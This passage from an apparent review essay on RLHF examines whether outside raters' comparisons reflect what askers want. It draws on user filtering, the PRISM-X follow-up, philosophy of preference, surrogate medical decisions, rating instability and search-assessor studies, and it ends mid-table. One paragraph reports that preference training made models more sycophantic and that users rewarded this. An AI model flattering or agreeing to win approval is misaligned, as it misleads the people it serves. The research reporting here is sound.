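First, the developer has a stronger model write one answer and a weaker model write the other. Usually one model writes both, so a careful reader has no stronger side to favor. Second, the developer estimates μ, the share of comparisons in which people in general prefer the stronger model's answer. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons for this.

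The third step connects μ to an individual user:

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, which runs from 0 for someone who flips a coin to 1 for someone whose choices follow those of people in general. If μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer 90% of the time and a coin-flipper 50% of the time. A user who picks it 70% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5, because 0.7 is halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. The formula doesn't use the prompt or the answers, so nobody has to read the user's conversations.

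A user with only a few votes might get a good or bad record by luck, so the fourth step pools information across users. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two calculations. Suppose the developer first assumes that half of all users are fully attentive and half are coin-flippers, with μ still at 0.9. One user picks the stronger model's answer 8 times out of 10. An attentive user is about 4.4 times as likely as a coin-flipper to produce that record, so the developer puts the probability that this user is attentive at 82%. For another user, who picks it 5 times out of 10, the probability is below 1%.

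The developer then averages these probabilities to get a new estimate of the share of users who are attentive. With only these two users, the estimate would be about 41%. The developer uses that estimate to recalculate each user's probability, and repeats both calculations until the numbers stop changing. The full method also estimates how attentive each group is and can treat attentiveness as continuous.

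Finally, the developer sets a minimum attentiveness and trains only on feedback from users who very probably exceed it. Cai and Li give 95% as an example of the required probability.

The method can't work from users' votes alone. A user who picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time could be paying full attention to two models that are close in quality (μ = 0.6, η = 1), or judging carelessly between two that are far apart (μ = 1, η = 0.2). Cai and Li therefore need an estimate of μ from another source, or at least a reasonable guess at its range. If experts supply the estimate, the developer is using a small set of third-party judgments to decide which first-person judgments to keep.

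Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users, with 400 users in the main experiments and up to 50 comparisons each. When a simulated user was paying attention, an existing reward model made the choice. Otherwise, the choice was a coin flip. In one experiment, a model trained on all the comparisons beat its untrained starting point on 58% of test prompts. Training only on comparisons from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the figure to 64%, and it would have been 67% if the developer had known everyone's true attentiveness. Filtering didn't help when the same model wrote both answers, as one would expect.

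This is decent evidence that the calculation works if users behave as the formula assumes. But whenever the simulated users paid attention, they all chose according to the same reward model, which was also used to evaluate the results. Real users may read carefully and still disagree about which model is better. For example, the AI judges playing a beginner in the vibe-testing study nearly always preferred the smaller model's longer explanations on one set of problems. A real beginner with that preference would look like someone who never reads the answers, so the filter would remove them. It would also remove someone who keeps choosing short, blunt messages for a sister who dislikes fuss, if the stronger model tends to write long ones.

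Because μ can vary between users, Cai and Li suggest grouping people by the subjects they ask about and estimating a separate μ for each group, such as doctoral students in mathematics, in chemistry and in biology. This should work where the developer knows the right groups in advance, but it won't help someone whose reasons come from private context.

### Going back to the same people

Another way to test whether one person's judgments are informative is to train a model on them and ask that person whether they like it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 530 of the original PRISM participants, who returned in September 2025. Each participant wrote a prompt, read four models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and picked a favorite.

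All four models came from Meta's Llama family. They differed in what they had learned about the participants:

| Model | What it used from PRISM | Share of first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized training | Everyone's judgments, plus a short learned code for each participant | 31.8% |
| Pooled training | Everyone's judgments, with no record of who made them | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | Nothing | 22.0% |
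| Personalized prompt | A written description of the participant | 17.7% |

If people had picked at random, each model would have received 25%. Both trained models clearly beat the ordinary one, and they kept their lead in longer conversations and in ones about participants' emotional wellbeing, which was not a category in 2023. The written descriptions made the results worse, mostly because the models with descriptions gave shorter answers. The researchers used small models for this part and caution that descriptions probably work better with the best commercial ones.

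So judgments that people made in 2023 still helped predict what they would like two years later. Of these people, 92% also agreed that what they had written about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share of them who used AI every day rose from 5% to 32%. However, about two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who did may have been the ones who liked this kind of study.

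The trained models succeeded partly because their answers were longer. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage much more than the personalized model's, which remained clear. Training also made the models more sycophantic, meaning quicker to flatter and agree, and participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher even at the same length.

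The personal code added surprisingly little. The personalized model's lead over the pooled one was at the edge of statistical significance for first answers, and it disappeared when participants ranked the models after a full conversation. Perhaps people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on the mixing of rater and topic. If participants returned with the same interests and ways of writing as before, the pooled model could have used the prompt itself to predict what that sort of person tends to like. It would then be partly personalized even without the code. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need people to judge answers on subjects they would never have chosen.

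## Whether a third-party comparison is a preference

When an outside rater picks B, the long, warm message to the sister, the developer records the choice as preference data. But the rater may not care what the sister receives, so it isn't obvious what, if anything, they preferred.

### Four things a click can express

The rater could have had any of the four thoughts in this table. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what would show that the rater was wrong.

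| What the click expresses | The rater's thought | What would make the rater mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| A preference about what a stranger receives | "I'd like this person to have B." | Nothing about the asker's wishes alone |
| A prediction | "This person would pick B." | The asker would pick A |
| A goodness-of-a-kind judgment | "B is the better apology." | B is a poor apology, for instance because it sounds insincere |
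| A choice of whichever label gets the work accepted | "They'll want me to pick B." | The people checking the work wanted A |

A goodness-of-a-kind judgment is a judgment that something is a good example of its kind, whether or not the judge wants it. A vegetarian chef can tell that a steak is well cooked.

Suppose the asker sees that a rater chose message B and says, "My sister would hate that." If the rater was predicting the asker's choice, the prediction was wrong. If the rater wanted the asker to send the kinder message, the rater may still want that, and the objection doesn't make the wish false. A rater who judged B the better apology can also keep that view, since a good apology can be wrong for a particular person. A rater who picked B to satisfy a reviewer has no reason to reconsider unless the reviewer objects.

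Often all four thoughts lead to the same choice. InstructGPT's frog story, for example, was better than GPT-3's reply by any of them. The thoughts lead to different choices when both answers are competent, and then the developer needs to know which one the rater had in mind.

The wording of a task can help show whether it asks for a preference. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts a question such as "Which best fits company policy?" with one about whether most people would find an answer offensive. The first asks for the company's view and the second for a prediction about the public. Coyne notes that a rater who is asked only which answer they prefer needn't be giving evidence about anything.

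Many real instructions are less clear. InstructGPT's labelers were supposed to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a labeler could judge harm by the company's standard, the community's or their own, and might not notice the ambiguity. The resulting data would mix several kinds of judgment, which Coyne suggests may partly explain why annotators often disagree. A majority vote counts one rater's taste, another's guess and a third's verdict on quality as answers to the same question.

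A developer can want labelers to choose the label that will pass a check, even though this may sound like cheating. Coyne describes a role called "extension", in which annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to read, and the designers can overrule them freely. Coyne puts InstructGPT mostly in this category, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened candidates partly on whether they agreed with the researchers. A conscientious labeler in this role asks what the researchers would say, and so does a labeler who only wants to keep the job, at least while someone is checking.

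### What makes something a preference

Economists disagree about what "preference" means. Hausman (2023) argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that a preference is a ranking of alternatives by everything the person considers relevant to the choice. It is comparative, so wanting A is not enough to prefer A to B. It is subjective because it depends on how the person understands the options. It is total because anything that influences the choice, apart from beliefs and practical limits, does so through the preference. On Hausman's account, a preference need not be careful or well informed and can rest on a whim, so a bored rater's quick choice could still express one.

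Totality is harder for an outside rater to satisfy. Hausman gives the example of Jill, who ranks alternatives by how much they would benefit her uncle. This ranking is partial, and it matches her preferences only if her uncle's benefit is all she cares about. A rater who compares two messages for helpfulness also makes a partial ranking. The rater might find one message more helpful and still prefer, all things considered, that people not use chatbots to write to their sisters.

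But preferences in Hausman's sense needn't be about the person's own interests. Abigail can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while correctly believing that the result won't affect her, or even that she would be better off if they lost. So a rater who has nothing to gain from either message may still prefer one.

A developer might try to avoid these questions by defining preferences through choices, an approach known as revealed preference. On a strict version, a person prefers x to y if they never choose y when x is available. Johanna Thoma, whose defense of revealed preference Hausman discusses, also counts hypothetical choices, so a person prefers x to y if they do or would choose x over y from some specified set of options. This approach seems well suited to RLHF, where the developer has thousands of clicks but no access to what anyone was thinking.

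But the rater chose a label, not the message the asker sends. The click shows, at most, that they would rather submit "B is better" than "A is better", which is compatible with all four readings. A developer could get closer to a revealed preference about messages by letting the rater's pick decide which one the asker receives, but InstructGPT's labelers could not decide this.

Hausman's main objection is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. In an example he takes from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he prefers it, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. Similarly, one rater may pick response B because they like it, while another likes A but picks B because it is longer and they believe reviewers reward long answers.

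Thoma proposes describing the options as the chooser sees them, in which case Tony never had Pizza Vesuvio to choose from. Hausman replies that nobody can then tell from Tony's behavior what his options were. The developer has the same problem, since they would need to know what each rater believed about the reviewers.

In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) argues against Hausman that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference. Similarly, a reward model using the Bradley–Terry formula can predict raters' clicks whether or not anyone knows what the clicks mean. That is enough if a developer only wants to predict raters, but one who wants to satisfy the people typing the prompts has to know whether the clicks are about what those people want.

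The economist John Harsanyi proposed a more demanding way to form preferences that take in other people's interests. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain the theorem behind it. Suppose each person's preferences follow the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and so do the preferences used to decide for the group. Suppose also that the group's decision favors x over y whenever everyone does. Then the value of an outcome x for the group must be a weighted sum of its values for the individuals:

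U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

U₁(x) is the value of x to the first person, and w₁ is that person's weight. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who had the same chance of becoming any of these people would count them all equally.

A rater who tries this with the two messages might think of ten people who could have typed the prompt. Six would each get one unit more from B. The other four have sisters who hate a fuss, and would each get three units more from A. A rater who predicts the asker's choice should pick B, which has a 60% chance of being right. A rater who chooses as if they were about to become one of the ten should pick A, because its total advantage is 12 units and B's is 6.

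Each U in the formula is that person's own utility, so the rater has to imagine having the asker's tastes as well as the asker's problem. InstructGPT's labelers had the easier task of asking themselves which answer they would rather receive. The Harsanyi-style rater does express a preference, but it depends on beliefs about ten strangers, which can be false. Comparing how much different people gain also requires further justification, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, and a plain A-or-B click doesn't record how much even one person gains.

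### Judging an answer good of its kind

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think RLHF data usually consists of preferences in any basic sense, and they base this on what researchers ask people to judge. Labelers for a language model judge how well answers follow instructions. In earlier work on robots, people judged how well a robot achieved its goal, which they could do without wanting anything from the robot. Both are judgments about a particular kind of performance, not about what is good overall or good for the user's life as a whole.

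A labeler who picks B because it seems more helpful would switch to A if A came to seem more helpful. So if the pick is a preference, it is derived from a standard of helpfulness, and a model can learn an approximation of that standard from the comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF in practice aligns a model with criteria for a role, and that people misdescribe it when they call it a way to align a model with somebody's preferences. They largely welcome this, since they think a general-purpose assistant should follow an ideal of good assistance that society has agreed on.

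Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' description fits InstructGPT well. It also explains why a developer might reasonably hire outside raters, since someone can recognize a good summary without having asked for it. But the problem of private context remains, because what counts as good depends more on the person being served in some tasks than in others. A summary is good largely because of how it relates to the original text, while a message to someone's sister is good partly because it suits the two of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant respects the values of the person it assists. A rater who judges B to be good assistance is therefore implicitly predicting something about the asker, and the prediction may be wrong.

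A good reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for someone who wants to keep the word "preference", is that people can have preferences about any state of affairs, including what other people get. Abigail has a preference about the Senate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a parent's concern for a child's well-being. A rater can likewise prefer that the stranger receive B, and this preference would be as real as one about the rater's own life.

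This reply shows that a third-party comparison can be a preference, but not that the comparisons developers collect usually are. OpenAssistant's volunteers had instructions to leave out their personal beliefs, and a volunteer who obeyed would have ignored some of what Hausman counts as part of a preference. The reply works better for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, whose participants judged answers to the researchers' prompts solely by their own opinion. Their choices probably did express preferences, though a participant may have been thinking about which answer they would like to read rather than which one a stranger should get.

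Many raters presumably want the asker to have whatever the asker wants. If a rater with this preference picks B when the asker wanted A, the rater's belief about what the asker wanted was false, though the preference was not. Coyne discusses a similar case, in which designers simply want a model to track the community's judgments, and concludes that they should choose annotators for their ability to track the community rather than to imitate the designers. By the same reasoning, if the aim is to give askers what they want, the developer should check raters' choices against the askers' own.

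Two sincere preferences can also conflict because they are about different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey that asks users whether they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence about what would benefit them in the short term, but many of them might say no if they also considered the law and the writers. An outside rater who cares about writers might pick a refusal where the asker would pick the story. Both picks would be preferences, so the developer would need some other basis for deciding which to train on.

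### Relatives who choose for patients

Medicine has a well-studied version of this problem. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors often turn to a surrogate, usually a relative. The surrogate should either make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment, or choose what is best for the patient, which is the best interests standard. Suppose a daughter approves dialysis for her unconscious father, who would have refused it. She was wrong if she was using substituted judgment, but if she was deciding by his best interests, the fact that he would have refused doesn't by itself show that she made a mistake.

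Researchers test substituted judgment by giving patients hypothetical scenarios, such as their heart stopping while they are in a coma after a stroke, and asking whether they would want treatment. Surrogates separately predict the patients' answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

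In a later review of research on dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) report a similar typical figure, a median agreement of 71%, but the results ranged from 33% to 100%. One study they list, with 300 pairs, found that surrogates predicted better if the patient had spoken to them in detail about end-of-life care, but another, with 2,750 pairs, found no benefit from earlier conversations.

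High agreement doesn't always mean that surrogates know much about the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Surrogates also said yes 195 times, and the pairs agreed 96% of the time. But two groups who said yes that often would agree about 95.1% of the time even if the researchers had paired them at random. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the pairs achieved:

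kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A surrogate who said yes on behalf of everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than the real surrogates.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tried a simple rule of this kind. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. It uses no information about the patient beyond this prognosis. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than average.

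This is fairly encouraging for outside raters. If close relatives predict a patient's wishes no better than a rule about what most people want, a stranger who has a good sense of what most people want may judge almost as well as someone who knows the asker. But the comparison covers hypothetical, mostly life-or-death decisions on which many people agree, and a choice between two competent chatbot answers may depend more on individual taste. The rule is also wrong about every patient who would want treatment in a permanent coma. A rater who always picks the message that most people would like is likewise wrong about every asker whose sister dislikes fuss.

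Surrogates don't always try to predict what the patient would want, even though the official standard requires it. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five said they wouldn't use software that predicts a patient's wishes, because they decided by the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside.

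Explicit instructions seem to help. One review cited in the life-story study found that relatives predicted better when researchers told them to use substituted judgment. A perspective instruction may therefore push raters toward prediction, but a developer can't assume that every rater will follow it.

Some of the surrogates' errors may occur because patients' wishes change. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies that followed patients' wishes over time. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their minds. A surrogate who remembers a conversation from last year may accurately report a preference that the patient no longer has.

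### When people's own ratings change

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference, whoever gives them. They draw on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and different ones may come to mind next time.

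One of the datasets Ghafouri and colleagues tested was PRISM, where participants scored answers in their own conversations. They looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts whose answers the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of 683 pairs, 136 were inconsistent. All but one of the 136 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and only 44 of those 65 had both answers from the same model.

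The other 71 pairs are poor evidence of unstable preferences. Someone who scores one answer 80 and another answer to the same question 50 may like the first one better, which is what RLHF tries to record. The same problem probably affects a more striking figure in the paper, that the median participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of their similar pairs. PRISM showed people up to four answers to their opening message, so many of those pairs were probably different answers to one prompt.

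The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. Their scores differed by 35 points on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
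| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that repeated the question word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

These cases show that someone can write a prompt, read the answer and still give a score that means very little. They don't show how common this is, because Ghafouri and colleagues examined only repeats whose scores differed by 15 points or more. The original PRISM researchers found much smaller gaps when one person scored identical answers within the same conversation.

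The researchers acknowledge that the categories also depend on their judgment. They put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges under non-attitudes, largely because they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one over another. But a participant might have scored a plain greeting low because another model's greeting on the same screen was warmer. The score would then depend on the other greetings shown, even though the participant's choice between any two greetings could stay the same.

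In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 raters scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be the same request in different words. For those three pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Large differences were rarer, at 5%, for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives.

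The paper's main results also come from PluriHarms alone. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a topic with how much they varied within random groups of that person's scores.

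That measure can penalize careful judgment. Suppose a topic has three mild prompts and two serious ones. One rater scores them 20, 20, 20, 90 and 90, and another scores all five 90. If their scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second rater looks more consistent and has the higher average, although the first may have read the prompts more carefully. The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

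The two datasets also can't show whether first-person judgments are more stable than third-party ones, because the raters answered different questions about different things. A harm rating is more naturally understood as applying a standard than as expressing a preference. Someone who rates the same dangerous request 100 and then 0 has applied the standard unreliably, regardless of what they want.

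People who rate answers to their own prompts can't misjudge what another asker wanted. An asker who picks the short message for their sister can also use what they know about her, if the need is real. But writing the prompt doesn't give a person a settled preference or ensure that their click expresses one. Anthropic's red-teamers wrote their own prompts and then chose the more harmful answer because the task required it. An outside rater with firm views about how a chatbot should treat people may express a more stable preference than a participant who typed "Hello" because a study required a conversation.

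## How closely outside raters match the person who asked

When an outside rater picks the wrong message for a stranger to send to their sister, the data doesn't show the mistake, because the stranger never sees the same two messages. To learn how often this happens, researchers have to collect judgments from both people. To say that one of them was mistaken, they also need evidence of which message was better that doesn't depend on either person's judgment.

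The cleanest experiment comes from web search, where companies were paying strangers to judge results years before ChatGPT. In 2013, two researchers compared those judgments with the searchers' own.

### Google's experiment with people's own searches

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) worked with a large pool of paid search assessors in the United States. Seven times over 19 weeks, they invited the assessors to open their own Google history and choose one query they had typed for personal reasons rather than for work. This produced 23,530 queries.

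In each of six experiments, assessors saw a query above two lists of ten results. They were told to pick the side "you would prefer if you were the user issuing the query", so outside raters had to take the asker's perspective. They could also answer "no preference". Each query went to the person who had typed it and to five others from the same pool. The screen didn't show whose query it was, so assessors could recognize their own only from memory. The same people were askers on some queries and outsiders on others, so differences in training or pay can't explain the results.

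In the first five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one list worse. They assumed that Google's ranking is, on average, better than any reshuffling of it. The last three columns of the table give the fewest assessors needed to show which list was better, and how much a developer would save by using askers.

| Experiment | Better list | Worse list | Askers needed | Outsiders needed | Saving |
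|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | Google's 1st result, then its 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | Google's top ten | The top ten with two results from places 2–5 and two from places 6–10 swapped | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| 3 | Google's top ten | The top ten with the 11th and 12th results inserted at places 2 and 3 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 4 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The same list with the 21st result inserted at place 5 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
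| 5 | Google's top ten | The top ten for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

Experiment 5 used only queries of at least five words. For example, the worse list of results for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" came from a search for "Chase Freedom double warranty".

Each judgment scored +1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse list. Askers averaged higher than outside raters in all five experiments. The difference was statistically significant in experiments 1, 2 and 5, but never larger than 0.049. If everyone had had to choose one of the lists, a difference of 0.049 would mean about two or three more correct choices in every hundred.

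Such a small advantage can still save many assessors because of how the required number depends on the average score, m:

number of assessors > C² / m²

The constant C depends on how confident the researchers want to be and how much the scores vary. Suppose C is the same for both groups, outsiders average 0.10 and askers average 0.14. A study then needs about half as many askers as outsiders, since (0.10/0.14)² ≈ 0.51. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.34, it needs only 22% fewer askers than outsiders. The same small advantage therefore makes the biggest difference to the number of people needed when the two lists are hard to tell apart.

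In experiments 2, 3 and 5, the better list was probably close to what askers had seen when they first searched, so they might have picked it because it looked familiar. Chouldechova and Mease designed experiment 1 to prevent this by making both lists differ from Google's real results after the first place. Askers still did better than outsiders, mostly because they answered "no preference" less often. In experiment 5, askers answered "no preference" about as often as outsiders but chose the worse list less often. Perhaps outsiders couldn't always tell that the missing word mattered.

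The experiment may understate what askers know. A searcher with an unusual need might correctly prefer the list containing Google's 45th result, and the scoring would count that as an error. The researchers also discouraged people from submitting highly personal or confidential queries, where private context probably matters most.

Experiment 6 tested a real change that Google was considering, using the 4,420 queries the change affected. Neither list was known to be better. In earlier tests, assessors had judged the change fairly negatively, while data from live traffic had been much more neutral. In the new experiment, outsiders were again negative and askers were close to neutral, a significant difference. Chouldechova and Mease couldn't publish the details of the change or the traffic data, and they admit that readers therefore have little reason to be convinced.

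If their account is right, though, experiment 6 is more worrying for a developer than the rest. In the other five, outsiders on average preferred the better list, so using them only took more time and money. In experiment 6, hiring more outsiders would have made Google more confident in a verdict its users apparently didn't share.

### When judges disagree but rankings hold

Search researchers had known for years that judges can disagree about individual results and still agree about which search engine is best. Much of the evidence comes from TREC, a workshop series run by the US standards agency NIST, where teams test their search systems on a shared set of topics and documents. A judge marks which documents are relevant to each topic, and those marks determine every system's score. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested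 whether a different judge would have changed the results.

The judges differed a great deal. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, who later repeated the study on newer data, put the overlap between Voorhees's judges at around 0.4, where 1 would mean identical judgments. Yet the different sets of judgments ranked the systems in nearly the same order. The usual measure of this is Kendall's tau:

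tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

Voorhees's tau was about 0.89, so around 94% or 95% of all pairs of systems kept their order when the judge changed.

Suppose a developer compares a brief chatbot with a chatty one on 100 prompts, and the people who wrote the prompts prefer the brief one on 60. Outside raters then judge the same answers and agree with them 75% of the time.

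| | Disagreements spread evenly | Disagreements favor the chatty one |
|---|---|---|
| Askers preferred brief (60 prompts): outsiders agree on | 45 | 35 |
| Askers preferred chatty (40 prompts): outsiders agree on | 30 | 40 |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 75% |
| Winner according to outsiders | Brief, by 55 to 45 | Chatty, by 65 to 35 |

In the first case, outsiders sometimes misjudge what an asker wanted, but their mistakes favor each chatbot equally often, so the chatbot that askers prefer still wins, by a smaller margin. In the second case, outsiders choose the friendlier answer whenever they are in doubt, as they did with the message to the sister, and the other chatbot wins. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether to trust a ranking.

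Voorhees's result is reassuring about the first kind of disagreement. However, the TREC judges had a written explanation of the information need, which raters of chatbot answers rarely get. Each topic came with a description and a narrative, averaging about 65 words, that supplied much of the context that would otherwise have stayed private.

The collection that Parry and colleagues relabeled, from TREC's 2019 competition, has no narratives. Its 43 queries came from the logs of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so none of the judges was the asker, and the comparison is between two sets of outsiders. Eight search researchers graded the results on a four-point scale, with two assigned to each query. Their agreement with the original judge and with each other was low, at 0.17 to 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

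Annotators disagreed partly because they guessed differently about why someone had typed a query. One query asked about the types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, that result from cerebral palsy. One annotator imagined a person who wanted to know how the condition would affect a sibling. The other marked nearly everything as irrelevant, imagining someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions. Both readings are reasonable, but the person who typed the query may have had neither in mind.

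Even so, the ranking of systems was about as stable as in Voorhees's study, with a tau of 0.88 to 0.90. The exceptions were mostly newer systems built on large language models or trained to imitate them. Some that used GPT-4o, for example, fell significantly under the new judgments. The best systems also matched the original labels nearly as well as people did. On a measure where 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.78 and 0.80, while the new human judgments, averaged and treated as a ranking, scored 0.81. When systems are that good, a small difference between them may reflect how one judge interpreted the queries. A developer choosing between two versions of a strong chatbot probably faces a similar problem.

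Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups of judges. Gold judges were task experts who had written the topics, silver judges were task experts who hadn't, and bronze judges were neither experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the groups was low, and system rankings changed by small but consistent amounts. According to Chouldechova and Mease, silver judges agreed with gold judges more than bronze judges did, which suggests that expertise can make up for some of what an outsider doesn't know about the asker.

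Two versions of the study's abstract differ on how much the changes in ranking matter. The published version calls test collections "not completely robust" and warns that bronze judges may not be able to replace the others. The version on NIST's website, which lists the study under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), calls them "somewhat robust" and says that bronze judges may be able to serve as replacements, with some caution. In both versions, the people who wrote the topics are the preferred judges.

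### Outsiders who rate as if they were the user

The nearest equivalent to Google's experiment in chatbot research, though not as clean, is DUO, a dataset from *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025). For it, 39 crowdworkers held 314 conversations with GPT-4o and a Llama model. In half, the worker described an emotional experience and the chatbot played a sympathetic listener. In the other half, the worker asked about a randomly assigned topic, such as the piano. After each conversation, the worker rated from 1 to 5 how much they had liked it.

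Three outsiders then read each of 96 conversations and were told to answer the same questions as if they were the user. For the 50 emotional conversations, the correlation between the outsiders' average rating and the user's was 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the 46 informational ones, it was 0.35.

Lower agreement on emotional conversations is what one would expect if private context matters. Someone talking about their own life knows much that a reader doesn't, while someone given a topic is asking a staged question. But the samples are too small to establish that outsiders do worse with emotional conversations. A rough calculation gives 95% ranges of −0.14 to 0.40 for the emotional conversations and 0.07 to 0.58 for the informational ones, which overlap heavily.

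The outsiders also barely agreed with one another. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.20 for emotional conversations and 0.11 for informational ones. An average of such inconsistent ratings can't correlate strongly with anything. If a is the typical correlation between two raters, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability = k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a)

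If a is 0.20, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.43. Its correlation with a user's rating could then be at most the square root of that, about 0.65, even if the user's rating contained no noise. For the informational conversations the limit is about 0.52. The correlation of 0.35 is therefore a fairly large part of what was possible, unlike the 0.14. More raters per conversation might have predicted users' ratings quite well in conversations about pianos without helping much in those about personal experiences.

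Outside raters can miss what a user disliked about a conversation. In one of the emotional conversations, a user who was excited about moving out west gave the conversation a 1, while the outsiders' average was 3.67. The user gave the chatbot 5 for consistency and 4 for empathy, but only 1 for having a speaking style like their own. Across the dataset, users tended to like a conversation more when they thought the chatbot's style was similar to theirs, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 in the two kinds of conversation. Outsiders' ratings of this similarity didn't match the users' at all.

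In another conversation, about preparing taxes, the chatbot opened with a breezy "Ah, taxes!" and kept making wrong guesses. The user rated the similarity between their own style and the chatbot's at 2, while the outsiders rated it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user remembered having to adapt to the chatbot, while the outsiders noticed that the two ended up sounding alike.

In informational conversations, outsiders' ratings of the chatbot's consistency, which they could check in the text, had a correlation of 0.47 with how much users liked the conversation. When outsiders tried to rate the conversation as the user would, the correlation was only 0.35. The sample was small, so this difference could easily be chance, but asking outsiders to imagine being the user may not always be the best way to find out what the user liked.

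People who guess at a user's satisfaction also disagree when they compare two conversations instead of scoring one. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying. Leaving out ties, they agreed 65.1% of the time. Only one annotator can be right when they disagree, so even if both were right every time they agreed, their average accuracy would be at most about 83%.

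### Experts who relabel users' votes

The researchers who run Chatbot Arena and two similar platforms have checked users' votes by having experts judge some of the same answers. Because the experts didn't ask the questions themselves, these checks also show how closely outside raters match the people who asked.

| Platform and comparison | User with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|
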